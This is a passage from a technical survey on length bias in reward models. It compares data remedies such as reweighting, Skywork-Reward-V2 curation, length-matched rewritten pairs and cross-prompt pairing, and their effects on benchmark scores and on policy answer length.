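The fifteen-part target lowered Easy accuracy on the harmless but alarming prompts by only 1.7 points, and it raised overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points. But it had the largest loss on RewardBench 2, possibly in part because it reversed the labels of 18% of the pairs. The milder target looks like the better choice, since it kept about two-thirds of the Hard gain with no measurable loss on RewardBench 2.

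All these figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because RM-Bench supplied both the targets and the test, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. Aiming for lower Easy accuracy can also penalise good data. Magpie Ultra, a large part of the Skywork collection, pairs competent answers with rejected ones from a model not trained to follow instructions, and some of the rejected answers are barely coherent. Most Magpie Ultra pairs helped at all three difficulty levels, but the method reduced their weight because they helped most on Easy.

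Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours on high-end NVIDIA B200 processors, and every new target requires another training run. Reusing the weights spreads that computation over several models. When Wang and colleagues applied the original weights to other models, Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B, with a standard error of 1.6. The value of a pair evidently depends on the model trained on it as well as on the data.

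### Curation in Skywork-Reward-V2

A developer can also collect far more pairs and check which labels are right, instead of adjusting a fixed dataset. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, did this on the largest scale. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs, kept 26 million, and used those to train reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The first of two stages covered about a million pairs over eight rounds. Human annotators checked labels under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and have code run before judging it. Language models labelled further pairs, using prompts that included similar examples humans had checked. After each round, the researchers tested the current reward model on the human labels and retrieved pairs similar to its errors to label in the next round.

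The second stage was automatic. If the best reward model so far ranked a pair the same way as its existing label, the pair could stay without another check. Otherwise, language models judged it again. The researchers also trained a separate reward model only on the human-checked pairs, and kept labels that matched both its ranking and that of either the best reward model or the language models.

The paper's main text describes randomising the order of the two responses shown to the language models to guard against position bias, but it describes no step that measures, caps or balances length. Any effect on length bias would therefore have come mainly through more accurate labels.

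The automatic stage could preserve a length bias. A reward model that scores long answers too highly will tend to match labels that prefer the longer answer, so those pairs are kept without a second judgment, while pairs in which the shorter answer won are more likely to be rechecked. The size of the effect depends on how biased the filtering models were, which can't be determined from the published scores.

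The finished models nevertheless did far better on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons than earlier ones:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 74.2% | 49.3% | 21.2 |
| V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 35.5 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 21.8 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, with relabelled pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 4.1 |

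For the last row, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in pairs they had discarded, then added those pairs to the training data.

Reweighting raised accuracy on Hard but lowered it on Easy. Here both rose, and so did accuracy on Normal, where the two responses have the same style. Much of the improvement therefore comes from judging content better. A reward model that scores correct content much higher will rank the correct answer first even if it still has some preference for length. Liu, Zeng and colleagues conclude that their data lead to less biased reward models, but the data alone don't guarantee this. The 0.6-billion-parameter model was trained on the same 26 million pairs and still had a gap of 35.5 points.

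Their ablations, which measure average scores across several benchmarks, suggest that careful human checking mattered most. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the average by 0.4 points. The full protocol, which included search engines and other tools, raised it by 3.2 points. Filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. The ablations don't report Easy and Hard scores separately, so we can't tell which step, if any, reduced the reliance on length.

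### Correct answers that lose for being verbose

Results on RM-Bench suggest that the Skywork models still lean towards longer or more heavily formatted answers. A test by Fein and colleagues on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, suggests the opposite. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions with more explanation and context, which raised their average to 477 words.

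A reward model that cares only about correctness should prefer the correct solution equally often in both versions. The last column shows what happened after the researchers removed a single direction from the reward model's internal activations, calculated from the average difference between verbose and concise solutions:

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Verbose, after the correction |
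|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, but it usually picked the correct one when that was much longer than the other. The four newer models, by contrast, did worse when the correct solution was verbose. The Allen Institute's model lost 25 points, which left it only slightly better than guessing.

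An 8-billion-parameter model may introduce mistakes when it rewrites a solution, and a reward model should penalise those. However, the correction restored most of the lost accuracy in three of the four newer models and hardly changed their accuracy on concise answers, which suggests that the main cause was verbosity rather than errors. The evidence that length itself was the cause is weaker, because the direction would also capture anything else the rewrites had in common, such as a laboured style.

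Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to data curation intended to remove the preference for verbose answers. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because it compares five finished reward models that differ in base model and training data as well as in curation. The Skywork paper's main text doesn't describe any curation aimed at length. An ablation would train the same base model on curated and uncurated pairs and run the GSM8K test on both resulting models.

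Liu, Zeng and colleagues started from the older Skywork collection, which can't by itself explain a penalty on long solutions in mathematics. When Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on that collection, it got 88.7% of RM-Bench's Easy mathematics comparisons right and only 21.4% of the Hard ones, so it strongly favoured the longer or more formatted solution. The collection does include one plausible source of a penalty on verbosity, 8,304 pairs from OffsetBias, where a brief answer often beats a long one.

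The two benchmarks may disagree because they vary answer length differently. RM-Bench condenses a detailed answer, while the GSM8K test pads a complete solution. A reward model could reward useful detail and still penalise padding. That would be reasonable when both answers are correct, but it becomes a fault when the model scores a wrong answer above a padded correct one.

A reward model that over-corrects for length in one setting can still give longer responses higher scores in another. Across all the responses in RewardBench 2, the four newer models' scores had a positive rank correlation with length, from 0.27 to 0.47. These figures combine different prompts, so they may partly reflect questions that call for longer answers and also tend to receive higher scores.

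The penalty may matter less when the candidates are unpadded answers from a single model. In a best-of-n test on GSM8K with 64 solutions per problem, the correlation between length and reward averaged only 0.076 in absolute value across the five reward models. The correction raised the average accuracy of the selected solutions from 62.1% to 62.8%.

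## Constructing pairs of matched length

Removing, reweighting and relabelling pairs can only make use of existing comparisons. If a dataset has few pairs of equally long answers that differ in accuracy, reweighting cannot add more. A developer can construct them, usually by having a language model edit existing answers. Two kinds of constructed pair matter for length bias: answers of the same length with different content, and answers of different length with the same content. Training a reward model only on the first kind can leave its length bias unchanged.

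### Kim and colleagues' procedure

Kim and colleagues, who presented their method at the AAAI conference in 2026, generate both kinds. They began with RLHFlow, a public collection of 699,000 preference pairs from seven sources, and sorted the responses into five bins: very short (up to 41 tokens), short (41–98), medium (98–204), long (204–377) and very long (above 377). Two responses in the same bin count as equally long. The procedure then runs as follows:

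1. **Select pairs.** They kept pairs whose preferred response was longer and in a different bin, but dropped those that set a very short response against a very long one. From the remaining 225,358 pairs they sampled 50,000.
2. **Change the length and keep the content.** GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote responses to match the length of the other response in the pair. It added or removed filler and repetition, paraphrased, or changed the format. This produced 474,000 pairs.
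3. **Change the content and keep the length.** The same model removed details, swapped facts, added examples, or replaced figurative language with literal statements. This produced 471,000 pairs.
4. **Filter the rewrites.** Token counts confirmed the length bin, and a small classifier judged whether the meaning had stayed the same.
5. **Look for flips.** A reference reward model scored the original responses, A and B, and then scored them again with one replaced by a rewrite of the same content at a different length. If A beat B but lost once cut to B's length, the preference had flipped. Kim and colleagues flagged a pair as length-biased if more than half of its rewrites caused a flip, which happened in 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%).
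6. **Build the training pairs.** For a flagged pair, let A′ be the version of A cut to B's length. The new pair sets A′ against B, with B as the chosen response. A second type of pair sets A against A″, a version of the same length with worse content, and A is chosen.
7. **Retrain.** After removing duplicates, they had 412,286 new pairs, split almost evenly between the two types, and fine-tuned reward models on them.

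Most flip ratios were close to 0 or 1, so the choice of one half as the cut-off rarely affected the outcome. A bigger worry is the reference model, which Kim and colleagues identify only as OpenLLaMA-3B, the name they also use for a plain language model without preference training. If they used that model, the new labels would depend on rankings that mean little.

### Scores close to guessing

They retrained an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model in two ways, by updating all its weights and by using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They also trained a reward model directly from the OpenLLaMA-3B language model. For comparison, they rebuilt ODIN, the method with separate outputs for length and quality, on the same language model.

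Their length test uses Arena pairs in which people preferred a response at least two bins shorter than the other:

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2, without Ties | Shorter response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Existing reward model | 48.6% | 29.3% | 24.9% |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 21.9% | 46.3% |
| Existing model, LoRA on the new pairs | 49.7% | 28.8% | 24.8% |
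| Existing model, all weights retrained | 50.6% | 27.6% | 49.3% |
| Language model trained on the new pairs | 48.6% | 27.8% | 50.8% |

(Kim and colleagues give the existing model's RewardBench 2 average as 25.0%, but its five category scores average 29.3%.)

Kim and colleagues conclude that their method reduces length bias without harming general performance. The last column shows that full retraining removed a strong preference for longer responses, but a coin flip would also score 50% there, and would do about as well as any of these models on RewardBench. After retraining, the existing model's RewardBench score fell from 71.8% to 49.1% on chat and rose from 33.4% to 52.9% on safety, where the right answer is often a short refusal. Kim and colleagues describe this as more balanced behaviour, but a model that had lost most of its preferences would produce the same pattern.

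Factuality on RewardBench 2 is an exception. Full retraining raised accuracy from 36.4% to 46.1%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Many of the new pairs differ by a swapped fact, so the model may have learned from them. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 35.0% to 24.4% over the same retraining.

The length test also leaves out pairs where the longer response won, so it can't distinguish a model whose scores don't depend on length from one whose scores don't depend on the response at all.

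### Why length cancels in a matched pair

Suppose a reward model's score has two parts, one for quality and one for length:

r = q + b × length

Here b is the reward for each extra token. The model is free of length bias when b is zero. Training depends only on the difference between two scores:

r_chosen − r_rejected = (q_chosen − q_rejected) + b × (length_chosen − length_rejected)

If the two responses are equally long, the last term is zero for any value of b. The loss is then the same for b = 0.003, 0 and −0.003, and its slope with respect to b is zero, so matched pairs leave the length preference undetermined. A model that starts with b = 0.003 per token can train on a million matched pairs, learn to judge content well, and still add 0.6 to the score of a response that is 200 tokens longer.

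Kim and colleagues argue instead that repeated training on pairs of identical length gradually weakens a model's sensitivity to verbosity. They replace the Bradley-Terry loss with a margin loss, max(0, 0.5 − r_chosen + r_rejected), but this also depends only on the difference between the scores, so b still cancels.

Real reward models don't store length in a separate number, and several things can still move b during training on matched pairs:

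- Many training set-ups include weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero and may take b with them.
- Matched pairs can widen the differences in q, which makes a fixed length bonus matter less. If the quality gap between a right and a wrong answer grows from 0.4 to 1.2, a bonus of 0.6 for the longer wrong answer no longer changes the ranking. The margin loss limits this benefit, because it stops rewarding wider gaps once they reach 0.5.
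- The pairs may not be matched very closely. A 98-token response and a 41-token one both fall at the edges of the "short" bin, although one is more than twice as long. If the rewriting model tends to write towards the top or bottom of a bin, b will drift accordingly.

The LoRA result fits the cancellation argument, since training on the new pairs barely changed the model's accuracy on the length test, from 24.9% to 24.8%. But it changed little else either, so LoRA may just have trained too weakly. Full retraining did change the length preference, but the matched pairs don't directly train the model to change it, and the fall in chat accuracy suggests that general forgetting played a part. The model trained from a plain language model may never have had a length preference.

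### Pairs that do determine it

Kim and colleagues intend A and A′, which have the same content at different lengths, to rank equally, with A″ below them and B above. However, they use the pairs of A and A′ only to detect flips. None of their training pairs compares A with A′, so nothing in training enforces the equal ranking.

One way to add it is to label the pair a tie. A tie counts as half a win for each response, so its loss is

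−½ log σ(r_A − r_A′) − ½ log σ(r_A′ − r_A)

The loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, which requires b = 0 if the responses have equal q but different lengths. Pairs with large length gaps determine b more firmly than pairs with small ones because, near b = 0, the penalty for a wrong b grows with the square of the gap. A pair that differs by 200 tokens therefore counts 100 times as much as one that differs by 20.

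*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) presents Crome, a method that combines both kinds of pair. Some pairs contain answers that differ in a single aspect of quality, such as factuality, while others contain answers that differ mainly in superficial features and are labelled as ties. A language model first lists the aspects of quality that matter for a question, and edits to the answers follow that list, so nobody has to name length or any other superficial feature in advance.

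Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen the rejected response in existing Skywork pairs and kept the original chosen response as the winner. They fine-tuned four reward models on 1,000 such pairs. Before fine-tuning, the models preferred the lengthened version of an answer 60.1% of the time on average, compared with 33.7% for people. Fine-tuning lowered the models' rate by 15.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 29.7), which closed more than half the gap, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. The models' rate of disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 points, with an interval from an 18-point fall to an 11-point rise.

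These pairs push b in only one direction, toward more negative values. Suppose the two responses in a pair start at equal length, the chosen one is better by 0.8, and lengthening adds g tokens to the rejected one. The chosen response then leads by 0.8 − b × g, so a more negative b always lowers the loss. The only limit on over-correction in the added data is the number of pairs, since 1,000 pairs can change b only by a limited amount.

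Lengthening the chosen response in a second copy of each pair would solve this. The leads are then 0.8 − b × g and 0.8 + b × g. With b at zero, the average loss is 0.37. If b × g is 0.6 or −0.6, the average rises to 0.41. Because the loss is convex, moving b away from zero raises the loss on one copy by more than it lowers it on the other, so b = 0 is best.

However, people may not want a score difference of exactly zero. The 33.7% means that they chose the shorter of two supposedly equivalent answers about two times in three. To match them, a reward model should score the longer version about 0.68 lower. Tie labels would set this penalty to zero, while always labeling the shorter version the winner would let it grow without limit. A developer who has human votes on a sample of rewrites can use the measured share as the label instead. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 89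 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and all three annotators agreed on only about one pair in six.

The OffsetBias pairs in the Skywork collection come from *OffsetBias* (2024), which includes a test with 34 pairs on length. As a judge, Llama 3 8B got 8 of them right. Training on the study's base data raised that to 26, and adding the OffsetBias pairs raised it to 29. Most of the improvement came from the base data, and the further gain of three pairs could be chance.

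### Answers borrowed from other prompts

Another way to make new pairs is to recombine existing responses. Singhal and colleagues tried "random pairing", which labels the rejected response to one prompt as better than the chosen response to another, randomly selected prompt. Only the first response is on topic, so the label is nearly always right. They added 25% more data this way, and adding 50% gave similar results.

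| Dataset | Accuracy, original → augmented | Length-reward correlation, original → augmented |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% → 62.5% | 0.72 → 0.35 |
| Stack | 70% → 72.6% | 0.55 → 0.37 |
| RLCD | 80% → 80% | 0.67 → 0.43 |

This is their only remedy that didn't lower accuracy. The one-point gain on WebGPT could be due to chance, but the gain on Stack, which has 10,000 test pairs, is probably real. On RLCD, the remedy also reduced the correlation far more than length balancing did.

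It is less clear why this works, since random pairing doesn't target length. Part of the effect may come from balance. Chosen responses tend to be longer, and the loser in each added pair is a response that was chosen in its original pair, so the longer response should lose more often than it does in the original data. But this can't account for much of the effect, because even if the longer response won only 45% of the added pairs, its overall win rate on WebGPT would fall only from 55.7% to 53.6%.

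Singhal and colleagues' training plots suggest another explanation. The model learned the added pairs quickly and confidently, as a separate group, and also became more confident about some of the original pairs. A response's length doesn't show whether it answers the prompt, so the added pairs may train the model to compare the response with the prompt, which would also help on ordinary pairs.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, take the idea much further. They combine each prompt's two responses with four from two other prompts. Besides the original pair, this gives 14 new ones:

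- Eight set an on-topic response against an off-topic one, and the on-topic response wins.
- Six set two off-topic responses against each other, and the label is a tie.

The ties compare answers that differ in length but are equally useless for the prompt. If a single b applied to all responses, the ties would push b to zero. A flexible model could instead learn to ignore length among off-topic answers and still reward it among on-topic ones.

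Most of the new pairs are too easy to be worth training on. Liu, Xiong and colleagues therefore scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. A tie passes this filter only if the model gave one off-topic response at least a 70% chance of winning. Since neither response answers the prompt, that preference probably reflects length, formatting or another superficial feature. The filter thus finds pairs that reveal the model's biases without anyone having to specify those biases in advance.

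The final training set had 2.4 million pairs, up from 700,000. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat pairs (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety (78.5% to 83.9%), while reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Learning to recognise off-topic answers does little to help a model find bugs in a program, and the added pairs may have diluted the examples that did help.

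These averages don't isolate length, and the ties may have contributed little. When the researchers trained the reward model without the ties, the policy trained with it gave answers averaging 1,722 characters, compared with 1,723 with the ties included.

Cross-prompt pairs also need some checking. Liu, Xiong and colleagues assume that even a rejected response is an acceptable answer to its own prompt, but this is false when the response is incoherent or harmful. A generic refusal causes the reverse problem, because it can be the right reply to a dangerous prompt even if it was written for a different one.

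### Checking the rewrites

Rewritten pairs depend on stronger assumptions. The first is that changing an answer's length doesn't change its meaning. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate lengthening with a one-sentence answer about the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds jogging and cycling as examples, a recommended 30 minutes a day, and the name of a stress hormone. The two answers therefore differ in content, and some readers would find the longer one more useful. Labelling them a tie or preferring the shorter one would penalise the added information.

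Kim and colleagues' filter is too weak to catch such cases. They trained their classifier on the rewrites themselves, labelling every length-changing rewrite as equivalent and every content-changing rewrite as different. They then used it to filter the same rewrites, and more than 99% of them passed. A classifier trained this way learns to recognise which instruction GPT-4o-mini received. Checking whether GPT-4o-mini followed the instruction requires an independent test, such as asking people or another model to list facts that appear in only one of the two versions.

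Labels can also be wrong when a rewrite deliberately changes the content. Kim and colleagues treat each content-changing rewrite as worse than the original, but one of their editing methods adds examples or emphasis. Their sample response describes a singer's career in general terms, and the "elaborated" version names two hit singles. The elaborated version is arguably better, yet it would be labeled as the rejected response in the training data. Swapping facts is safer if the original facts were right, but if one was wrong, the swap could correct it.

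In the pairs built from flips, the label comes from the reference model's ranking at matched length. This assumes that the model ranks responses accurately by content when their lengths match. A reward model that does this poorly will often change its ranking after any edit, and the procedure records each change as a corrected label. To measure how often the model's ranking is right, annotators could relabel a few hundred of these pairs without seeing it.

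The last assumption is that rewrites have no recognisable style. In the half of Kim and colleagues' data that compares A with A″, the original is always preferred to the GPT-4o-mini rewrite. A reward model could get all these pairs right by detecting GPT-4o-mini's style, without judging content. This might help explain why the retrained models score close to chance on benchmarks, where that style doesn't mark the wrong answer.

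Bharadwaj and colleagues' training pairs have the same weakness, because only the rejected response is a rewrite. Their test pairs are better designed. They follow *RATE* (2024), a method for measuring which features a reward model responds to. GPT-4o lengthens an answer and then shortens the lengthened version, and the pair consists of these two rewrites, so both responses carry GPT-4o's style. But the test uses the same model and lengthening prompt as the training data, so some of the 15-point improvement could come from the reward models learning to penalize the way GPT-4o pads an answer.

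A developer can test whether a reward model is sensitive to the rewriter's style by pairing original responses with rewrites that keep both content and length. If the style has no effect, the model should score the rewrite higher in about half the pairs. Otherwise, the developer can rewrite both responses in every training pair, or make sure that rewrites are preferred as often as they are rejected.

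### What generation costs

| Method | New text | Change in training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing RLHFlow by removal | None | At least 140,000 fewer |
| Random pairing | None | 25% more |
| RRM | None | About 1.7 million more |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | 1,000 rewrites | 1,000 more |
| Kim and colleagues | About 945,000 rewrites | 412,286 new pairs |

The first row is based on a count by Liu, Xiong and colleagues, who found that the chosen response is longer in around 60% of the RLHFlow pairs. Balancing can therefore keep at most 80% of the pairs, or about 560,000. That is more than Kim and colleagues constructed from the same collection, and their new pairs are less varied than the same number of independent pairs would be, because they all derive from 23,651 originals, at about 17 each. Kim and colleagues also appear to have retrained on the new pairs without mixing in ordinary preference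 data, which may have hurt the models more than any flaw in the rewrites.

Generating the rewrites costs far less than checking them. If a rewrite averages 200 tokens, 945,000 of them come to about 190 million tokens, or $190 at $1 per million. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 per judgment and collected three judgments for each pair. At that rate, checking all 412,286 pairs would cost about $1.2 million. Checking a random sample of 1,000 pairs would cost $3,000 and estimate the share of bad labels to within about 3 percentage points.

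## Checking whether the trained policy still writes longer answers

Developers balance preference data mainly so that the policy won't learn to pad its answers, but few studies have trained a policy with the resulting reward model and measured the length of its answers. A study needs to compare the policy with its SFT model to see whether answers still grow during training, and with a policy trained against an ordinary reward model to see how much balancing the data changed their length. Several of the studies below report only one of these comparisons.

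### Policies trained on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD

Singhal and colleagues ran PPO against the reward models from three of their data remedies: length balancing, random pairing (which adds off-topic answers as losers) and truncation (which keeps about half the pairs, selected by an earlier model's confidence). Each cell gives the average length in tokens over about 500 answers, followed by the share of simulated comparisons won against the standard PPO policy:

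| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| PPO, balanced data | No result | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
| PPO, random pairing | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |
| PPO, truncated data | 141 (44%) | 244 (44%) | 97 (50%) |

Balancing worked best on Stack. The balanced policy's answers were 27% shorter than the SFT model's, and they still beat the standard policy's. Any preference for long answers among the simulated annotators would have counted against the balanced policy, so it can't explain the win. The 256-token cap on answer length might explain some of it. The standard policy's answers averaged 257 tokens, which means nearly all of them hit the cap, and some of the published samples break off mid-sentence. A judge may well prefer a finished answer of 148 tokens to an unfinished one. But the random-pairing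 policy also hit the cap and won 58% of its comparisons, so answers can improve in other ways too. The cap also makes it impossible to tell how long the standard policy's answers would otherwise have become.

Remedies applied during PPO did much less to shorten answers on Stack. Tripling the KL penalty left the average answer at 250 tokens, and rescaling the rewards left it at 249. With a penalty on length, the reward did not rise during training.

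On RLCD, standard PPO increased the SFT model's average answer length by 35 tokens. PPO on balanced data increased it by 23, so about two-thirds of the lengthening remained. The balanced policy also lost more comparisons than it won, with a 44% win rate. Subtracting a length penalty during PPO gave the same win rate with shorter answers, averaging 72 tokens.

The WebGPT result is probably missing because PPO failed to raise the reward. The table has a dash in its place, and a dash marks such failures in a similar table in the same paper, according to that table's caption. Lamparth and colleagues interpret the gap the same way. The balanced WebGPT reward model was hardly better than guessing, so its scores may have been too noisy for PPO to optimize.

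Bu and colleagues trained a Vicuna-7B policy using a reward model trained on balanced WebGPT data. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, the policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the SFT model and 261 for the policy trained with an ordinary reward model. With GPT-4o as the judge, it won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%. GPT-4o may have favoured the longer answers, but the reward model had also over-corrected for length, which probably explains why the policy wrote 37% less than the SFT model.

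The correlation between length and reward in a reward model is a poor predictor of how long the policy's answers will be. On RLCD, random pairing produced the lowest correlation of the four reward models but the longest answers. On WebGPT, truncation barely changed the correlation but reduced the increase in answer length from 130 tokens to 41.

### Constructed and curated pairs

Three other data remedies have policy results:

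| Remedy | Starting model | Policy, ordinary reward model | Policy, remedied reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' rewritten pairs | 2,061 | 2,048 | 1,118 |
| Crome's rewritten pairs | Not given | 3,572 | 3,445 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2's curated pairs | 192 tokens | Not tested | 204 tokens |

Kim and colleagues don't state a unit for their lengths, but the benchmark they used, AlpacaEval, normally counts characters. Their ordinary reward model strongly favoured longer responses on fixed pairs, but PPO against it left the average length almost unchanged. The rewritten pairs led to a policy whose answers were 46% shorter than the SFT model's, so they shortened answers rather than preventing an increase. A second policy, whose reward model had learned preferences only from the rewritten pairs, had an average length of 1,072.

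The shorter answers also scored better on AlpacaEval. Against answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, the win rate rose from 28.5% with the ordinary reward model to 32.6% with the retrained one. The length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if both sides wrote equally long answers, rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, though most of this larger gain comes from the adjustment for length. The policy kept its win rate while writing about half as much, which is surprising because its reward model scored close to chance on the RewardBench tests.

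One possible explanation is that the SFT model's answers contained a lot of padding, and that a reward model that scores content poorly could still train the policy to drop it. But short answers alone didn't ensure a high win rate. The ODIN policy's answers in the same experiment averaged 1,026, yet its length-controlled win rate was only 12.2%, below the SFT model's 17.0%. Lamparth and colleagues therefore suggest that the ODIN run may have failed.

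The Crome figures, also from Lamparth and colleagues' survey, come from three rounds of DPO. Crome shortened answers by less than 4%, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. In separate best-of-n tests, Crome's reward model selected refusals to harmless prompts 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than the ordinary reward model did.

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B against the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Over four training runs, the average answer length rose from 192 to 204 tokens (95% confidence interval 194 to 212). The increase is small, but training capped answers at 256 tokens and no run used a reward model trained on uncurated pairs, so the result can't show how much the curation helped.

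### ChatGLM's mixed results

Hou and colleagues balanced the preference data for ChatGLM in bins of similar length gaps, then trained policies of two sizes. This table gives the average answer length in tokens and the change from the SFT model, recalculated from the lengths:

| Model | 6 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 255.3 | 305.6 |
| PPO | 237.4 (−7.0%) | 379.6 (+24.2%) |
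| DPO | 427.5 (+67.5%) | 410.9 (+34.5%) |

The length increases the paper reports for the larger model, 22.9% for PPO and 32.6% for DPO, don't match its token counts. The paper also states that every trained model wrote longer answers than its SFT model, which contradicts the figure for the smaller PPO policy.

The larger PPO policy's answers got longer despite balancing, so balancing doesn't guarantee stable length. The experiment can't show whether balancing reduced the increase, because Hou and colleagues didn't train a policy with unbalanced data. The reward model also helped select the training pairs for the DPO policies, whose answers lengthened much more.

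The longer answers may have been better. In human comparisons on 400 instructions, the larger PPO policy won 30%, lost 15% and tied the rest. Its lead was 32 points in creative writing but only 2 in mathematics. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may have raised the scores that GPT-4 gave for creative writing. The smaller PPO policy also improved, from 4.58 to 4.90 out of 10 on a Chinese benchmark judged by GPT-4, and its answers became slightly shorter if the table is correct.

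Hou and colleagues report that they could not fully remove bias from the reward model. During PPO they subtracted the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt, which made training more stable. The subtraction can't remove a preference for length, because it lowers the reward of every answer to that prompt by the same amount.

### How answers can lengthen after balancing

A formula helps to separate the possible causes. Lamparth and colleagues work through a simplified case in which the features of the SFT model's answers are normally distributed and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty then differs from the SFT model in average length by:

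change in average length = Cov(length, reward) / β

The covariance measures how length and reward vary together among the SFT model's answers to a prompt. In more realistic cases, the formula is approximate and holds only while the policy stays close to the SFT model.

The covariance is the length-reward correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of length and reward. This may explain why the correlation predicted policy length so poorly. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving β, and it doubles the covariance but leaves the correlation unchanged. On WebGPT, random pairing made the reward model more confident about some of the original pairs. If random pairing also spread out the rewards on RLCD, the policy's answers could have grown more in length despite the lower correlation. Singhal and colleagues don't report the spread, so this is only a guess.

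Now split the reward into quality and a fixed amount b per token, as in the discussion of matched pairs:

change in average length = [b × Var(length) + Cov(length, quality)] / β

Balancing can fail to bring b to zero, as may have happened on RLCD, where the correlation was still 0.62 afterwards. Even if b is zero, the second term remains. Suppose length has a standard deviation of 50 tokens, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.3. With β at 1 and b at 0.003, the first term adds 7.5 tokens and the second adds 15, so removing the length bias completely would still leave two-thirds of the lengthening.

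The second term covers anything the reward model rewards that also adds length, such as worked steps, examples, caveats, lists and headings. Only some of these help the reader. A reward model that gives higher scores to answers with headings, whether or not the headings help, will still make the policy's answers longer after the data is length-balanced, because headings add tokens.

In this example, the policy's average length would stay the same only if b were −0.006, at which an answer 200 tokens longer than an equally good one would score 1.2 lower. If the SFT model's better answers tend to be longer, a policy that keeps its original average length was probably trained with a reward model that penalises length, so an unchanged average is a poor target for a remedy.

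Policies can also write answers longer than those in the preference data. Balancing equalises wins and losses at each length gap, but the same 50-token gap may separate answers of 100 and 150 tokens or of 500 and 550. If the data contain few answers above 400 tokens, the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores longer ones. The responses in ChatGLM's preference data averaged 268 tokens, while the larger PPO policy's answers averaged 380. In RLCD, the responses in the data averaged 45 tokens and the balanced policy's answers averaged 82.

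A policy can also write answers longer than any it was rewarded for in training. Singhal and colleagues capped generation at 156 tokens during PPO on WebGPT. When they raised the cap to 256 for testing, the standard policy's answers averaged 230 tokens.

More direct evidence comes from DPO, which implies a reward through the probabilities it raises and lowers. Park and colleagues (2024), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found that this implied reward correlated only weakly with length on responses like those in the training data, but substantially on the policy's own answers. Adding a length penalty shortened the policy's answers, but in 11 of 12 settings length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in their implied reward. Tests on held-out pairs would have missed most of this dependence on length.

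### Why a fixed test set can't certify a remedy

Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score calculated from a test set can always predict whether a remedy will improve the policy or make it worse, even if the test set includes the true quality of every response. The outcome also depends on the model from which policy training starts.

Their proof uses three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The original reward adds all three, and the remedy removes length. On the test set the features are unrelated, so the remedy appears to remove the length bias and leave everything else alone. The same reward models then train policies from four different starting models. By the covariance formula, removing the reward for length changes the average of each feature by minus its covariance with length, divided by β. With β at 1 and every feature's variance at 1, the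 results are:

| Covariance of length with quality | Covariance of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Success |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | Bias substitution |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Over-correction |

The remedy raises quality if the starting model's longer answers tend to be worse, as in the first two rows, and lowers it if they tend to be better. The test scores are the same in all four cases because the test set and the reward models don't change.

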